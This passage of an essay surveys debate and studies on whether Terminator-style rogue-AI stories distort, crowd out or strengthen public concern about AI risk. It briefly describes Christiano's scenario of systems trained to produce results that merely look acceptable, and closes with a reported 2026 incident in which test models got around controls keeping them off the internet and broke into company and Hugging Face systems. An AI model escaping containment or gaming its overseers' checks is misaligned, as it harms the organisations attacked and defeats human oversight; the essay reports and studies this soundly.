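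His objection is partly mathematical. A forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes, but a storyteller has to pick one and fill in the details. Suppose a story consists of 100 independent yes-or-no details. It is then one of 2¹⁰⁰ possible stories, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. If all are equally likely at first, each bit of evidence halves the number remaining, and it takes 98 bits to get down to four. It is reasonable to single out one story and ask whether it is true only after that narrowing. Someone who begins with "Will it be like *The Matrix*, yes or no?" has singled out a story before anyone has started gathering the evidence for it.

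Because of the film, people also ask who will win, or whether AIs will really be like that, rather than how many kinds of mind an AI might have or how much depends on how people build the first ones. Yudkowsky remarks that a good way to corrupt the debate would be to make everybody start by refuting *The Terminator*. He was warning against bringing up the film, but his point also counts against denying the likeness, since a speaker who opens with "it's not like Terminator" has started from the film too.

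### A correction that misled

Dylan Matthews's Vox article is headlined "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier." As evidence, Matthews retold Christiano's slow and sudden scenarios. He explained the "influence" that AI systems seek in the sudden scenario using the examples of a start-up that needs to win over investors and a campaigner who needs to win over members of Congress. In his version of that scenario, the machines are therefore very persuasive. They still give advice after society breaks down, and some people still listen.

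The researcher Carl Shulman raised the problem in the comments on *What failure looks like*. He partly blamed Christiano's phrasing, which he thought regularly left readers with the impression that no robot army ever seizes control, and he cited the Vox article as proof. Christiano agreed that Matthews had misread him. He had used "influence" to mean control over resources, including armies, and he conceded that the word probably gives people the wrong idea. He also conceded that his phrase "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. He could not tell whether Matthews's misreading had led to the headline or was made to fit it.

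A reader who trusted the article would fear machines that talk people into things and stop worrying about machines that command weapons. Matthews meant to correct a false picture but, for one of the two scenarios, replaced it with another. skluug adds that the article also gets the film wrong by saying that people built Skynet to slaughter people. In a reply under skluug's essay, a commenter who is evidently Matthews admits to not having seen *The Terminator* in a while and promises to be clearer about what "influence" means.

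Shulman and Christiano then found it hard to agree on what a writer should emphasize. Christiano expected failure to come before any robot army could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to lose than in an open war. Stressing this may lead readers to conclude that unity would save them, when it would only buy time, but stressing the army may lead them to think it is what matters, when people would be in trouble even without one. Shulman replied that AI ends up controlling the means of force either way, and that saying so helps people understand where the process leads.

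Christiano had a further reason for keeping robots out of the foreground. He thinks that when people picture machines killing everyone, they look for a goal that would stop an AI from doing that, and so become optimistic about obviously inadequate solutions. In his slow scenario, developers build systems that avoid killing people, perhaps by training them to produce results that look acceptable on video, but the videos still look fine after things have gone badly wrong. He therefore accepts that one kind of failure might end with a robot army, but thinks that picturing this ending does little to show people what they need to prevent.

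The BBC article that Yglesias cites gives a second example of a misleading correction. It reassured readers that AI systems at the time could play board games and recognise faces but were "a long way off being able to control a body". In Slow Boring, Yglesias calls this a red herring because Skynet doesn't need a body to launch its missiles. The reassurance would also stop being true once robots improved.

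"It's not like Terminator" is at least as ambiguous as "it's like Terminator". A listener could take it to mean that no machine will hate people, that there will be no robots with guns, or that no AI will ever take control, and many researchers would agree with only the first two. A speaker can avoid this by naming the part of the film that is wrong. Even then, readers may fix on any single vivid story and think it is the main or only thing to worry about, a concern that another researcher, Wei Dai, raised about Christiano's own essay.

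### Different evidence for each complaint

Suppose researchers give two groups the same warning about AI, but one group's copy has a picture of a metal skull above it. If the skull causes disbelief, that group should report less concern, and some members should say the warning sounds like a film. If it causes misdirection, they may be as worried as the other group or more so, and the effect will appear only when researchers ask what could go wrong, whether an AI without a robot body could do it, and what the government should do. A rise in concern would be evidence against disbelief but not against misdirection. Both could also happen at once in different people. If a fifth of readers scoff and become less concerned, while another fifth become more concerned by the same amount, average concern will not change.

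Interviews in Budapest offer some early evidence on both. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 university students in non-technical subjects, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction unprompted. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight referred to it anyway. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." This supports Drezner's view that people have the film in mind whether or not a speaker mentions it.

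Only six students called science fiction entirely unrealistic, and two called it highly realistic. Most thought it contained some truth, greatly exaggerated. But they tended to put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away, which gives people little reason to act now. A survey that asked only whether AI might one day threaten humanity would miss this, because a student could say yes without feeling any urgency. A few students even became more positive about AI because they found the films too negative. Based on the interviews, Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns because they resemble film plots, but they did not measure this.

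The interviews fit misdirection better. When the students imagined a very bad future, they described uprisings, machine dictatorships and people no longer being needed, and said much less about nearer problems such as biased algorithms. The questions partly encouraged this, because the interviewers asked for a very negative long-term future and mentioned robots as well as AI, so the robots in the answers did not all come from films. In the later interviews, after many students had used ChatGPT or similar tools, they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. Using AI may have done more to correct the picture than any warning about films, although the two waves involved different students and much else had changed between them.

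Not every film made the students think of war. One student used *WALL-E*, in which people sit around all day while machines do everything for them, to describe a future in which humans are no longer useful. That future is much closer to gradual disempowerment than to Skynet.

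## The case that rogue-AI stories crowd out slower failures

A person who understands a warning about rogue AI and takes it seriously can have less time for a flawed hospital algorithm as a result, so crowding out doesn't depend on ridicule or a false picture of the danger. Two groups of writers who disagree about nearly everything else believe this happens. Critics of existential-risk talk want more attention for the harm AI does today. Some researchers who take existential risk seriously want more attention for a slow route to catastrophe that they think takeover stories obscure.

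### Attention taken from present harm

In a 2023 editorial, the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes the editors' comparison of such talk to "a magician's sleight of hand". The editors also thought the spectre of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies, because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating them.

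Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, had already linked the complaint to films. They said the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's public warnings reminded them of science-fiction blockbusters, and they asked readers to notice when science fiction is "dressed up as science" and to look at today's problems instead.

Alex Hanna, who directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender list some of those problems in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Their examples include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that underpays workers. They accuse company laboratories of using pseudoscientific reports to turn regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios. Part of their case was that language models cannot reason.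 That is much harder to maintain now, but a wrongful arrest does the same harm whether or not the model can reason. Hanna and Bender have not changed their minds, and in a podcast episode from May, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026), they criticized a panel on the existential threat of AI that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted.

These harms overlap only partly with failures that no one intends. Someone who makes a deepfake of a classmate does so deliberately, but a landlord who relies on a screening program may turn away good tenants without meaning to. More attention to present harms would therefore not necessarily mean more attention to the unintended ones.

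### A slow route to the same end

Kulveit and colleagues say that discussion of large-scale AI risk concentrates on deliberate misuse and abrupt grabs for power by systems with the wrong goals. Technical researchers therefore look for ways to keep AI systems honest or unable to use dangerous abilities, and policy researchers design tests for those abilities. An AI system could pass all these tests and still contribute to gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

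Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the two routes decisive risk and accumulative risk. Decisive risk is the possibility that an abrupt, large-scale event causes an existential catastrophe. Accumulative risk is the possibility that smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She thinks the usual discussion overlooks accumulative risk, partly because of how people define their terms. Toby Ord, the philosopher skluug quoted on asteroids, describes an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event and excludes a combination of events that is bad in sum. Anyone who adopts that definition excludes accumulative risk before looking at any evidence.

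Her example is set in 2040. Deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, household devices are easy to hack, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. People could perhaps live with any one of these problems. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents, and markets crash. Governments can't coordinate a response because nobody trusts what they hear, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

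In a decisive catastrophe, one system causes the damage and every resource it acquires makes it harder to stop. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, many systems each disturb part of society, the disturbances amplify one another, and each leaves less capacity to repair the next. This failure is only partly unintended, since someone presumably launched the cyberattack and other people spread the disinformation on purpose. But no one intended the fragility that let these harms grow into a collapse.

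Kasirzadeh also objects to treating social harm and existential risk as separate subjects. She cites an interview in which Hinton said his concerns "are different" from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, the harms Gebru studies could be the early stages of what Hinton fears. Kasirzadeh adds that a growing number of scholars do not assume a sudden takeover.

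### The argument step by step

Both groups need the same four claims:

1. Attention to risks is limited.
2. Rogue-AI stories take a large share of the attention that goes to AI risk.
3. That attention does not spread to other AI risks.
4. The neglected failures matter enough for the loss to count.

The first three are empirical, so researchers can check them by counting articles, examining budgets or running experiments. The last is only partly empirical. It depends on how likely and how harmful the slower failures are, but also on how to weigh a wrongful arrest today against a catastrophe that may never come, which is a question of values that no experiment can settle.

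Rogue AI's large share of coverage alone proves very little about whether it crowds out slower failures. Suppose a newspaper publishes 30 articles a year about AI risk, all about slower failures. Rogue AI then becomes a big story and the total rises to 100 articles, 60 of them about rogue AI. Slower failures now get 40% of the coverage instead of all of it, but 40 articles instead of 30. Whether rogue AI crowded them out depends on how many articles about slower failures the newspaper would have published otherwise. If it would have published 30, the rogue-AI story led to 10 more. If it would have published 50, because hospitals and banks were buying more AI that year, the story led to 10 fewer, even though coverage of slower failures grew.

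### Limited attention

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, explains why attention to one danger would reduce attention to another. It responds to a May 2023 statement in which the research group Center for AI Safety and many leading scientists said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Richards and colleagues argue that governments pass only so many laws a year and academics can't study every risk at once. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a whole society can end up focusing on the same thing. They give asteroids as an example of sensible rationing. An impact could wipe out humanity but is improbable, so governments spend little on preventing it and concentrate on problems such as clean energy.

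They conclude that making extinction by AI a global priority "necessarily implies" taking attention and resources from current problems, such as biased decisions and lost jobs. This follows if the total attention and resources are fixed, but they also need to show that. They admit that talk of a rogue superintelligence can draw policymakers and the public to AI safety, although they worry that the emotive subject may backfire. If it draws in people who had ignored AI, total attention grows.

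The total amount of attention is probably more fixed in some places than in others. A parliament has a limited number of sitting days, and a bill about rogue AI can take one that a bill about automated hiring might have used. A research funder, by contrast, can ask for a bigger budget. Worry is even less limited, since a person can become afraid of two things at once. The philosopher Price accepts that time and money are finite but thinks this is a reason to study near and distant risks together, because separate specialists may duplicate work or miss connections.

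### The share that rogue AI takes

For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 academics from computing, the social sciences, the arts and other fields in the summer of 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Asked which stories about AI were most common, the experts mentioned *The Terminator* more than any other film, followed by *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They disagreed about how likely superintelligence was but agreed that the topic drew attention away from the opportunities of AI and from critical and diverse voices. One remarked that vivid thought experiments can make a subject easy to talk about even if the greatest risk lies elsewhere. Another expected the future to be "more like Google than like The Terminator".

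Several interviewees pointed out that science fiction often doesn't show the people who design and operate the machine. One worried about officials who blame a computer system for decisions they ought to answer for. An audience used to stories in which the machine acts alone may not think to ask who bought it or who was supposed to check it.

These interviews are better evidence of what experts found annoying than of what the public was hearing. Chubb and colleagues acknowledge that they studied experts' beliefs about stories rather than the stories themselves, and that their questions encouraged interviewees to treat the dominant stories as already known. Surveillance and the power of large technology companies also came up as common themes, so even in these experts' view, rogue AI was not the only prominent subject. The experts mostly wanted to hear about AI that helps with housework, looks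 after old people or models the climate, and about what people hope for from AI, rather than about failures. If rogue-AI stories became less popular, stories like these might replace them, and correlated error would be no better known.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large journal databases in September 2024 for academic work on existential risk from AI and kept 81 of the 233 results. Many of the papers compared AI with human beings and presented it as a rival that would eventually overtake them. A considerable proportion brought in consciousness, sentience or self-awareness, often without explaining how a machine would acquire them. Almost none discussed the material and political conditions that AI depends on, such as who owns the data centres. One of the few exceptions described the corporate market as a machine that already manipulates people to earn a return on capital.

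The review supports the complaint of Kulveit and colleagues about their own field, but its search terms included "rogue ai" and phrases about uncontrollable AI, which made papers of that kind easier to find. Bareis and colleagues describe tendencies without counting how many papers show each one. They acknowledge that critics seem to publish elsewhere, and their search came four months before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared. The review also covers only writing about existential risk, where one would expect rogue AI to take up a lot of space. It can't show how much rogue AI takes up of all attention to AI's dangers, including news about bias, jobs and misinformation.

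### Whether the attention spreads

Some people who fear a takeover reply that worries about AI usually reinforce one another. They argue that someone who learns of a new danger from AI rarely worries less about the others, and that most remedies for one danger either help with the others or have no effect on them. If they are right, a reader who first becomes interested in AI through *The Terminator* may also come to worry about hospital algorithms. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have tested this claim directly for individual concern. The claim could be true of readers and still fail in a legislature, where a bill has room for only so many clauses and opponents can attack the weakest of five arguments and ignore the rest.

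The reply is also less reassuring for Kulveit and colleagues than for the critics of existential-risk talk, because remedies for different catastrophes can conflict, while remedies for bias and extinction seldom do. For example, people with a vivid fear that one company or government will control all advanced AI may want to spread the technology widely. That could make it harder to restrain any of the systems, and it could make a slower catastrophe more likely by speeding up the competition that pushes people out of the economy.

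Richards and colleagues believe that prioritizing existential risk may get in the way of work on known problems, but that work on known problems does not get in the way of preventing extinction. For instance, limits on publishing AI models might make sense for stopping a system from spreading beyond human control, but they could hamper rules that promote transparency or prevent monopolies. Researchers who must fill in forms about extinction may also have less time to ask whether their results are reproducible or their models biased. Richards and colleagues grant that some measures serve both aims, such as keeping autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons.

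In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan agree that dealing with present problems could help prevent extinction, but they see this as a reason to talk about both. The one-way claim is probably too strong. A remedy that works on today's systems may fail on more capable ones, and the people and money it takes are then unavailable for something better. For example, teaching hospital staff to double-check a chatbot's answers would catch ordinary mistakes but do much less about a system that was good at hiding what it did.

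*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful test of the whole argument. It reconstructs what it calls the Distraction Argument from the *Nature* editorial and other popular criticism. In this version, existential-risk talk draws attention from present harm in four ways: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to focus on systems that do not exist yet. The paper asks whether each effect is real, whether existential-risk talk causes it and whether it would distract anyone. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, so he is not a neutral judge.

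Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew almost eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion. But ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than existential-risk talk for both the investment and the fear, and some of the money could pay for work on present problems. Executives are also prominent in policy debates, but tobacco and energy executives were just as prominent while they played risks down, which suggests that wealth and position are enough to explain that prominence. Existential-risk talk could still contribute, because an executive who is already powerful can find it useful.

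The evidence on companies is thinner. Google took its Gemini image generator offline in early 2024 after it produced inaccurate and biased pictures, and whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety. Swoboda and colleagues infer that companies respond to present harms, and that OpenAI wanted less discussion of every kind of harm. Two episodes can't show how companies behave when they lobby. For politicians, they cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills about deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. This is a good counterexample to any claim that politicians always focus on distant dangers, but it covers one state in one year.

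They conclude that the Distraction Argument is largely unsupported. Internet searches about AI ethics and the harms it studies had held steady or grown, and organisations that work on it had kept their funding. This does not rule out a loss, because interest might have grown faster without the talk of extinction. They accept that some competition is real. For example, someone who worries about discrimination might prioritise removing bias from training data, which might be useless to someone who worries about extinction.

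Swoboda and colleagues did not test Kulveit and colleagues' complaint that talk of a takeover distracts from a slower loss of control. They take existential risk to mean extinction, and they consider two main routes to it: accidents or misuse, and systems with goals that conflict with human interests. So they asked whether talk of extinction distracts from present harm.

### Whether the neglected failures matter enough

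The argument is easiest to make for present harms, because nobody needs a forecast to show that a wrongful arrest is bad. It is harder to make for the slow catastrophes described by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, because they may never happen.

Price wrote his essay to defend attention to existential risk against *Nature*, but his reasoning also supports paying attention to slower failures. He argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. For AI that might threaten the whole species, he suggests a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk based on the record of commercial aviation, which he puts at about one serious accident in 10 million flights. If gradual disempowerment had even a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in permanent ruin, the risk would be 10,000 times that limit.

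Richards and colleagues would call this a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad, however unlikely it is. They think enormous stakes can make any remote danger look more important than everything else. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. But his rule only helps decide which dangers deserve consideration. A takeover and a slow collapse could both easily meet his standard, and dividing attention between them would then require knowing roughly how likely each is.

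Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She answers that today's world is much more tightly connected, and cites covid-19 as a local crisis that disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble spreads fast, but weaker evidence that a collapse would be permanent, because most of those economies and supply chains recovered.

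Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a broader criticism of both scenarios. He credits them with including the economy, politics and culture, but objects that losses lead to further losses and society moves towards disaster without serious opposition. He argues that people interpret events and act on them. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and beliefs about AI can likewise change how people use, regulate or fight it. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Jedlička therefore expects trends to split, reverse or jump, and considers a smooth decline unlikely.

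This does make a gradual scenario less likely to run to its end as written. But the objection is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people would not notice and stop the process. They expect lobbying and competition to defeat any resistance. Still, they have not shown that resistance would fail, and past technologies give Jedlička some reason to doubt that it would.

However, he thinks that merely expecting very powerful AI could cause major social conflict before such AI exists, which he calls a social singularity. If he is right, slower failures might matter for the conflicts they start as well as the damage they do directly.

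Jedlička's criticism also depends on people noticing the failures they would need to resist. Dockers can see machines taking over their port and go on strike, but applicants rejected by five lenders can't see that all five used the same model, so they have nothing to organise against until somebody compares the lenders. If rogue-AI stories keep people from looking for failures of this kind, they also weaken the resistance that he expects to stop those failures.

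## Whether rogue-AI messages raise concern or are dismissed as fiction

Critics of the *Terminator* comparison expect people to scoff at it, while its defenders expect it to make the danger feel real. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) came close to testing this by showing a Terminator to some people and not to others, then asking them all about AI. The questions measured support for AI, however, rather than fear of it.

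### Terminator pictures

In March 2020 the researchers surveyed a representative sample of 1,936 American adults. Everyone read a short definition of AI. One group then read a hopeful sentence, that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. Another read a frightening one, that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences and a fourth read neither. The researchers also randomly assigned people to see different pictures. Some saw an Amazon smart speaker and the logo of Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Some saw two friendly household robots. Some saw a Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film. The rest saw no picture. This made 16 combinations of text and pictures, with about 120 people in each.

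Everyone then rated their support for developing AI, spending public money on AI research, and banning AI altogether. The researchers reversed the answers about a ban and averaged all three into a score from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support).

The film pictures had no clear effect by themselves. If the pictures made no difference, gaps this large between the picture groups would still turn up about a quarter of the time (p = .25). The sentences mattered slightly more. Support averaged 2.59 after the hopeful sentence and 2.41 after the frightening one, but neither differed reliably from the 2.50 average among people who read no extra sentence.

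Pictures and sentences did have an effect in combination, which statisticians call an interaction. The effect of the pictures depended on the sentence shown with them, so averaging across the sentences can hide it. Support for AI was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film machines with the sentence about the end of humanity. It was highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the smart speaker and Siri with the hopeful sentence.

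The gap of about half a point overstates the pictures' effect, because the two groups also read different sentences. Everyone who read the frightening sentence averaged 2.41, so those who saw a different picture or none must have averaged about 2.5. The pictures of film machines therefore lowered support by perhaps a quarter of a point. Chance probably widens the gap too. With 16 groups of this size, the highest and lowest would differ by nearly 0.3 on average even if neither pictures nor sentences had any effect. The interaction as a whole is unlikely to be due to chance (p = .01), but it accounts for only about 1% of the variation in people's answers.

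This is mild evidence against the idea that film images make people laugh off a warning. People who saw the Terminator with the sentence about the end of humanity seem to have felt worse about AI than people who read the sentence alone. If the image had made the warning look ridiculous, they should have felt more at ease. This combination is also the one that matters most in journalism, where an editor may put a picture of a metal skull above an article about extinction.

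However, people's support for AI doesn't show whether they believe in its risks. Someone might come to think a takeover likely and still want public money for research, since some of that research could prevent it. Another person might turn against AI only because the pictures are unpleasant. The experiment also took place more than two years before ChatGPT, when most people had little experience of AI to compare with the pictures. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that their participants did not know enough about AI to interpret the pictures without a sentence to guide them. People who use a chatbot every day may react differently.

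### Killer robots and keen viewers

Language from films, like pictures from films, may raise concern or lead people to dismiss a warning as fiction. Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, call them "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of scaremongering. The political scientist Charli Carpenter found in an early survey that support for a campaign against the weapons was the same whether she called it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons". She concluded that people find the weapons themselves frightening, whatever they are called.

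Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young then ran an experiment, described in Good Authority, with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They asked people which of a list of hit films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half the sample answered this before the questions about weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards. The researchers also varied whether they called the weapons "killer robots". Neither the label nor the reminder of the films had a significant effect on the sample as a whole.

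People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had just answered the questions about films. This held only for the keenest viewers. Young and Carpenter randomly assigned who got the reminder, but they couldn't assign who had spent years watching robot films, so these viewers may differ from other people in ways unrelated to the films. When people explained their views in their own words, most gave moral or tactical objections, and only a few mentioned science fiction.

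This result may not apply directly to rogue AI, for two reasons. Opposition to the weapons was already high, so the label had little room to raise it. And a weapon that kills without a human decision is something like a killer robot, so calling it one adds very little. The word "Skynet" in a headline about a chatbot would add much more, and might frighten people or amuse them.

Films might also change attitudes slowly, over years of viewing. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) looked for this effect by resurveying 1,205 people from the 2020 survey about six months later. How much science fiction people watched did not predict whether they had become more or less supportive of AI.

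Watching science fiction did matter in combination with other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, keen science-fiction viewers had a predicted support score of 2.89, compared with 2.30 for people who did not watch it. News about AI was mostly favourable at the time, and it may have led viewers to think that the friendly machines were realistic and the menacing ones exaggerated. Talking about technology was linked to lower support among keen viewers, with a predicted score of 1.77 for those who often discussed new technology and 2.65 for those who never did. Brewer and colleagues suspect that frightening films give people more to talk about than reassuring ones.

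These are a statistical model's estimates for people at the extremes. Adding the combinations to the model raised the share of variation it explained from 48.5% to only 49.3%. Hours of science fiction are a poor measure of exposure to rogue AI, because the genre includes helpful machines such as Data in *Star Trek*. In a later survey of 1,035 Americans, *Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024) found that people who watched more science fiction were more supportive of AI image generators.

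Respondents to the 2020 survey also gave the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. About 11% mentioned science fiction, and just 35 of the 1,936 named *The Terminator* or Skynet. About 13% mentioned a danger, such as surveillance, lost jobs or the end of the world. Only about 1% mentioned both. People who named a danger were less supportive of AI than others with similar politics, education and habits, but people who named science fiction were not.

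A film can be the first thing a person thinks of without making that person hostile to AI. A far larger share of the students in Budapest mentioned science fiction, but they had a whole conversation to do so, while most answers in the American survey were a word or a short phrase. The film is probably somewhere in most people's minds, as Drezner argued, but it doesn't seem to determine what they think.

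### Warnings that people read or hear in full

Most warnings about AI are longer than one sentence and usually contain an argument. They also tend to describe AI in human terms, as something that thinks, wants and decides. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment, run from January to May 2026, that tested whether such language affects readers.

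Researchers gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages of ordinary articles about language models or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest what to watch or buy. Half the articles described the systems in human terms. For instance, one included the claim that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the plainer version referred to the mechanisms behind the models. The wording made little or no difference to most of what the researchers measured, including views on whether people might lose control of AI. In the short run, hinting that a machine has a mind is apparently not enough to alarm people, though a single sitting can't show what years of such language might do.

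Another 97 people read extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms from AI, including a passage that compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which measure how many times more likely the data are if views changed than if they didn't. The factor was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and about 37 for safety testing.

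The result on loss of control, the topic closest to rogue AI, was inconclusive. This may be because the experiment had only 97 participants and its questions about control were different before and after the reading. The questions about safety testing also changed, so some of the apparent fall in confidence may come from the new wording. The question about AI's effect on society stayed the same, so its result is the most trustworthy of the three.

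An Oxford master's dissertation compared articles about AI risk written in different tones. Its author, who posted a summary online as Johanna, randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different version of an article explaining that AI could become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by getting out of control. The first version described only the dangers, the second emphasised promising ways to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. The fourth group read none of the articles.

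Readers of the frightening version rated the existential risk from AI highest, followed by readers of the mixed version and then the hopeful one. On a scale from 1 (extremely low risk) to 7 (extremely high risk), 9% of the frightening version's readers chose 7, compared with 2% of people who read no article. The frightening version's readers were also a third as likely as people who read no article to choose 1.

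But readers also found the frightening article less credible than the others. In Johanna's analysis, fear raised their estimates of the risk more than doubts about the article lowered them. This gives some support to both Piper and skluug. An alarming message makes its writer somewhat less credible, as Piper would expect, but on average it still makes readers more worried.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the writer's goal. The frightening article most increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support for the agency was highest among readers of the hopeful version, but the differences between the three were small enough to be chance. Readers of the hopeful version also thought regulation more likely to work, and people who are terrified but doubt that any remedy would work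 have less reason to support one.

Johanna advises caution because the dissertation tested many things without firm hypotheses. It also used only one article for each tone, so, as a commenter pointed out, the results might be due to some other difference between the frightening article and the rest. The experiment is still better evidence of how worried people become than the one with Terminator pictures, because its questions were directly about the risk.

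Talks can change minds too, at least among people who choose to attend. Nate Soares, president of Yudkowsky's institute, spoke at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put objections to him for about 35 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 89 people answered the same questions before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, rose from the band around 50% to the band around 70%.

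The median overstates the change. Most people, 61%, gave the same answer both times, and the average rose by only about six percentage points. Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, and one of them gave the talk they were assessing. People may also have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just listened to for an hour, even in an anonymous survey. The main weakness on the question of dismissal is that people who consider human extinction from AI a silly idea were unlikely to attend an evening lecture on it. The audience put the risk at around 50% before the talk began.

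These studies are all much smaller than the three experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, which had more than 10,000 participants according to the University of Zurich but mainly tested whether fear of catastrophe displaces other worries. Still, the smaller studies had similar results. People who read or heard a serious warning about catastrophe tended to become somewhat more worried about AI, and none of the studies found that such a warning backfires on average.

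### How many sceptics mention science fiction

Averages can still hide a minority who dismiss the warning, and the simplest way to find them is to ask people why they disagree. Most Americans agree with the 2023 extinction statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which ranks the risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a Rethink Priorities survey, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed, and a poll for the AI Policy Institute, cited by Kestin and Soares, found that 70% of voters agreed. For a later study, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans to explain their answers and sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed.

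| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | 123 |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | 80 |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | 74 |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% | 30 |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | 30 |
| AI is not intelligent, conscious or independent enough | 5.0% | 17 |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | 10 |
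| AI has no body | 0.6% | 2 |

Some people gave more than one reason, so the rows overlap. About ten people, fewer than 1% of participants, dismissed the risk as science fiction or blamed films for the fear. One said that people who worry "watch a little too many sci fi movies", much the same joke as Matthew Green's. If ridicule of films were the main obstacle to taking AI risk seriously, such answers would probably be far more common.

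The true number is probably higher. The researchers counted only explicit mentions of fiction, so a person who wrote of "catastrophic fairy tales" might not be among the ten. Many of the 80 who simply denied that AI would cause extinction gave no argument, and some of them may have been thinking of a film. Rethink Priorities also acknowledges that people are not always aware of their real reasons. The statement is a single sober sentence that doesn't mention robots, so the answers show how many people think of fiction unprompted. A headline with "Terminator" in it could lead many more to do so.

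Some responses show traces of the false picture that Piper and Yudkowsky complained about. Some of the 17 who considered AI incapable of causing harm wrote that a computer can't be conscious, and one saw no reason for an AI to take over because it has no emotions. Two thought it would need a body. These people think the danger is a robot with feelings, and they feel safe because they don't see one. They outnumber those who complained about science fiction but are still a small part of the group.

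The most common reason for disagreeing, given by 123 people, was that other problems should come first. These people often objected to the comparison with nuclear war or thought climate change was more urgent. Their disagreement is about how high the issue should rank, and some of them probably considered AI a real risk, so a more convincing story about rogue AI would not necessarily win them over.

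One of the other reasons is weaker now than it was in 2023, when a respondent could write that Siri was unable to transcribe a text message reliably, so extinction seemed a long way off. Anyone arguing today that AI is not yet a threat has to account for much more capable systems, and for at least one case in which such systems broke out of a test.

### The Hugging Face incident

That case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of the company's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards. The company calls the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that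 AI agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

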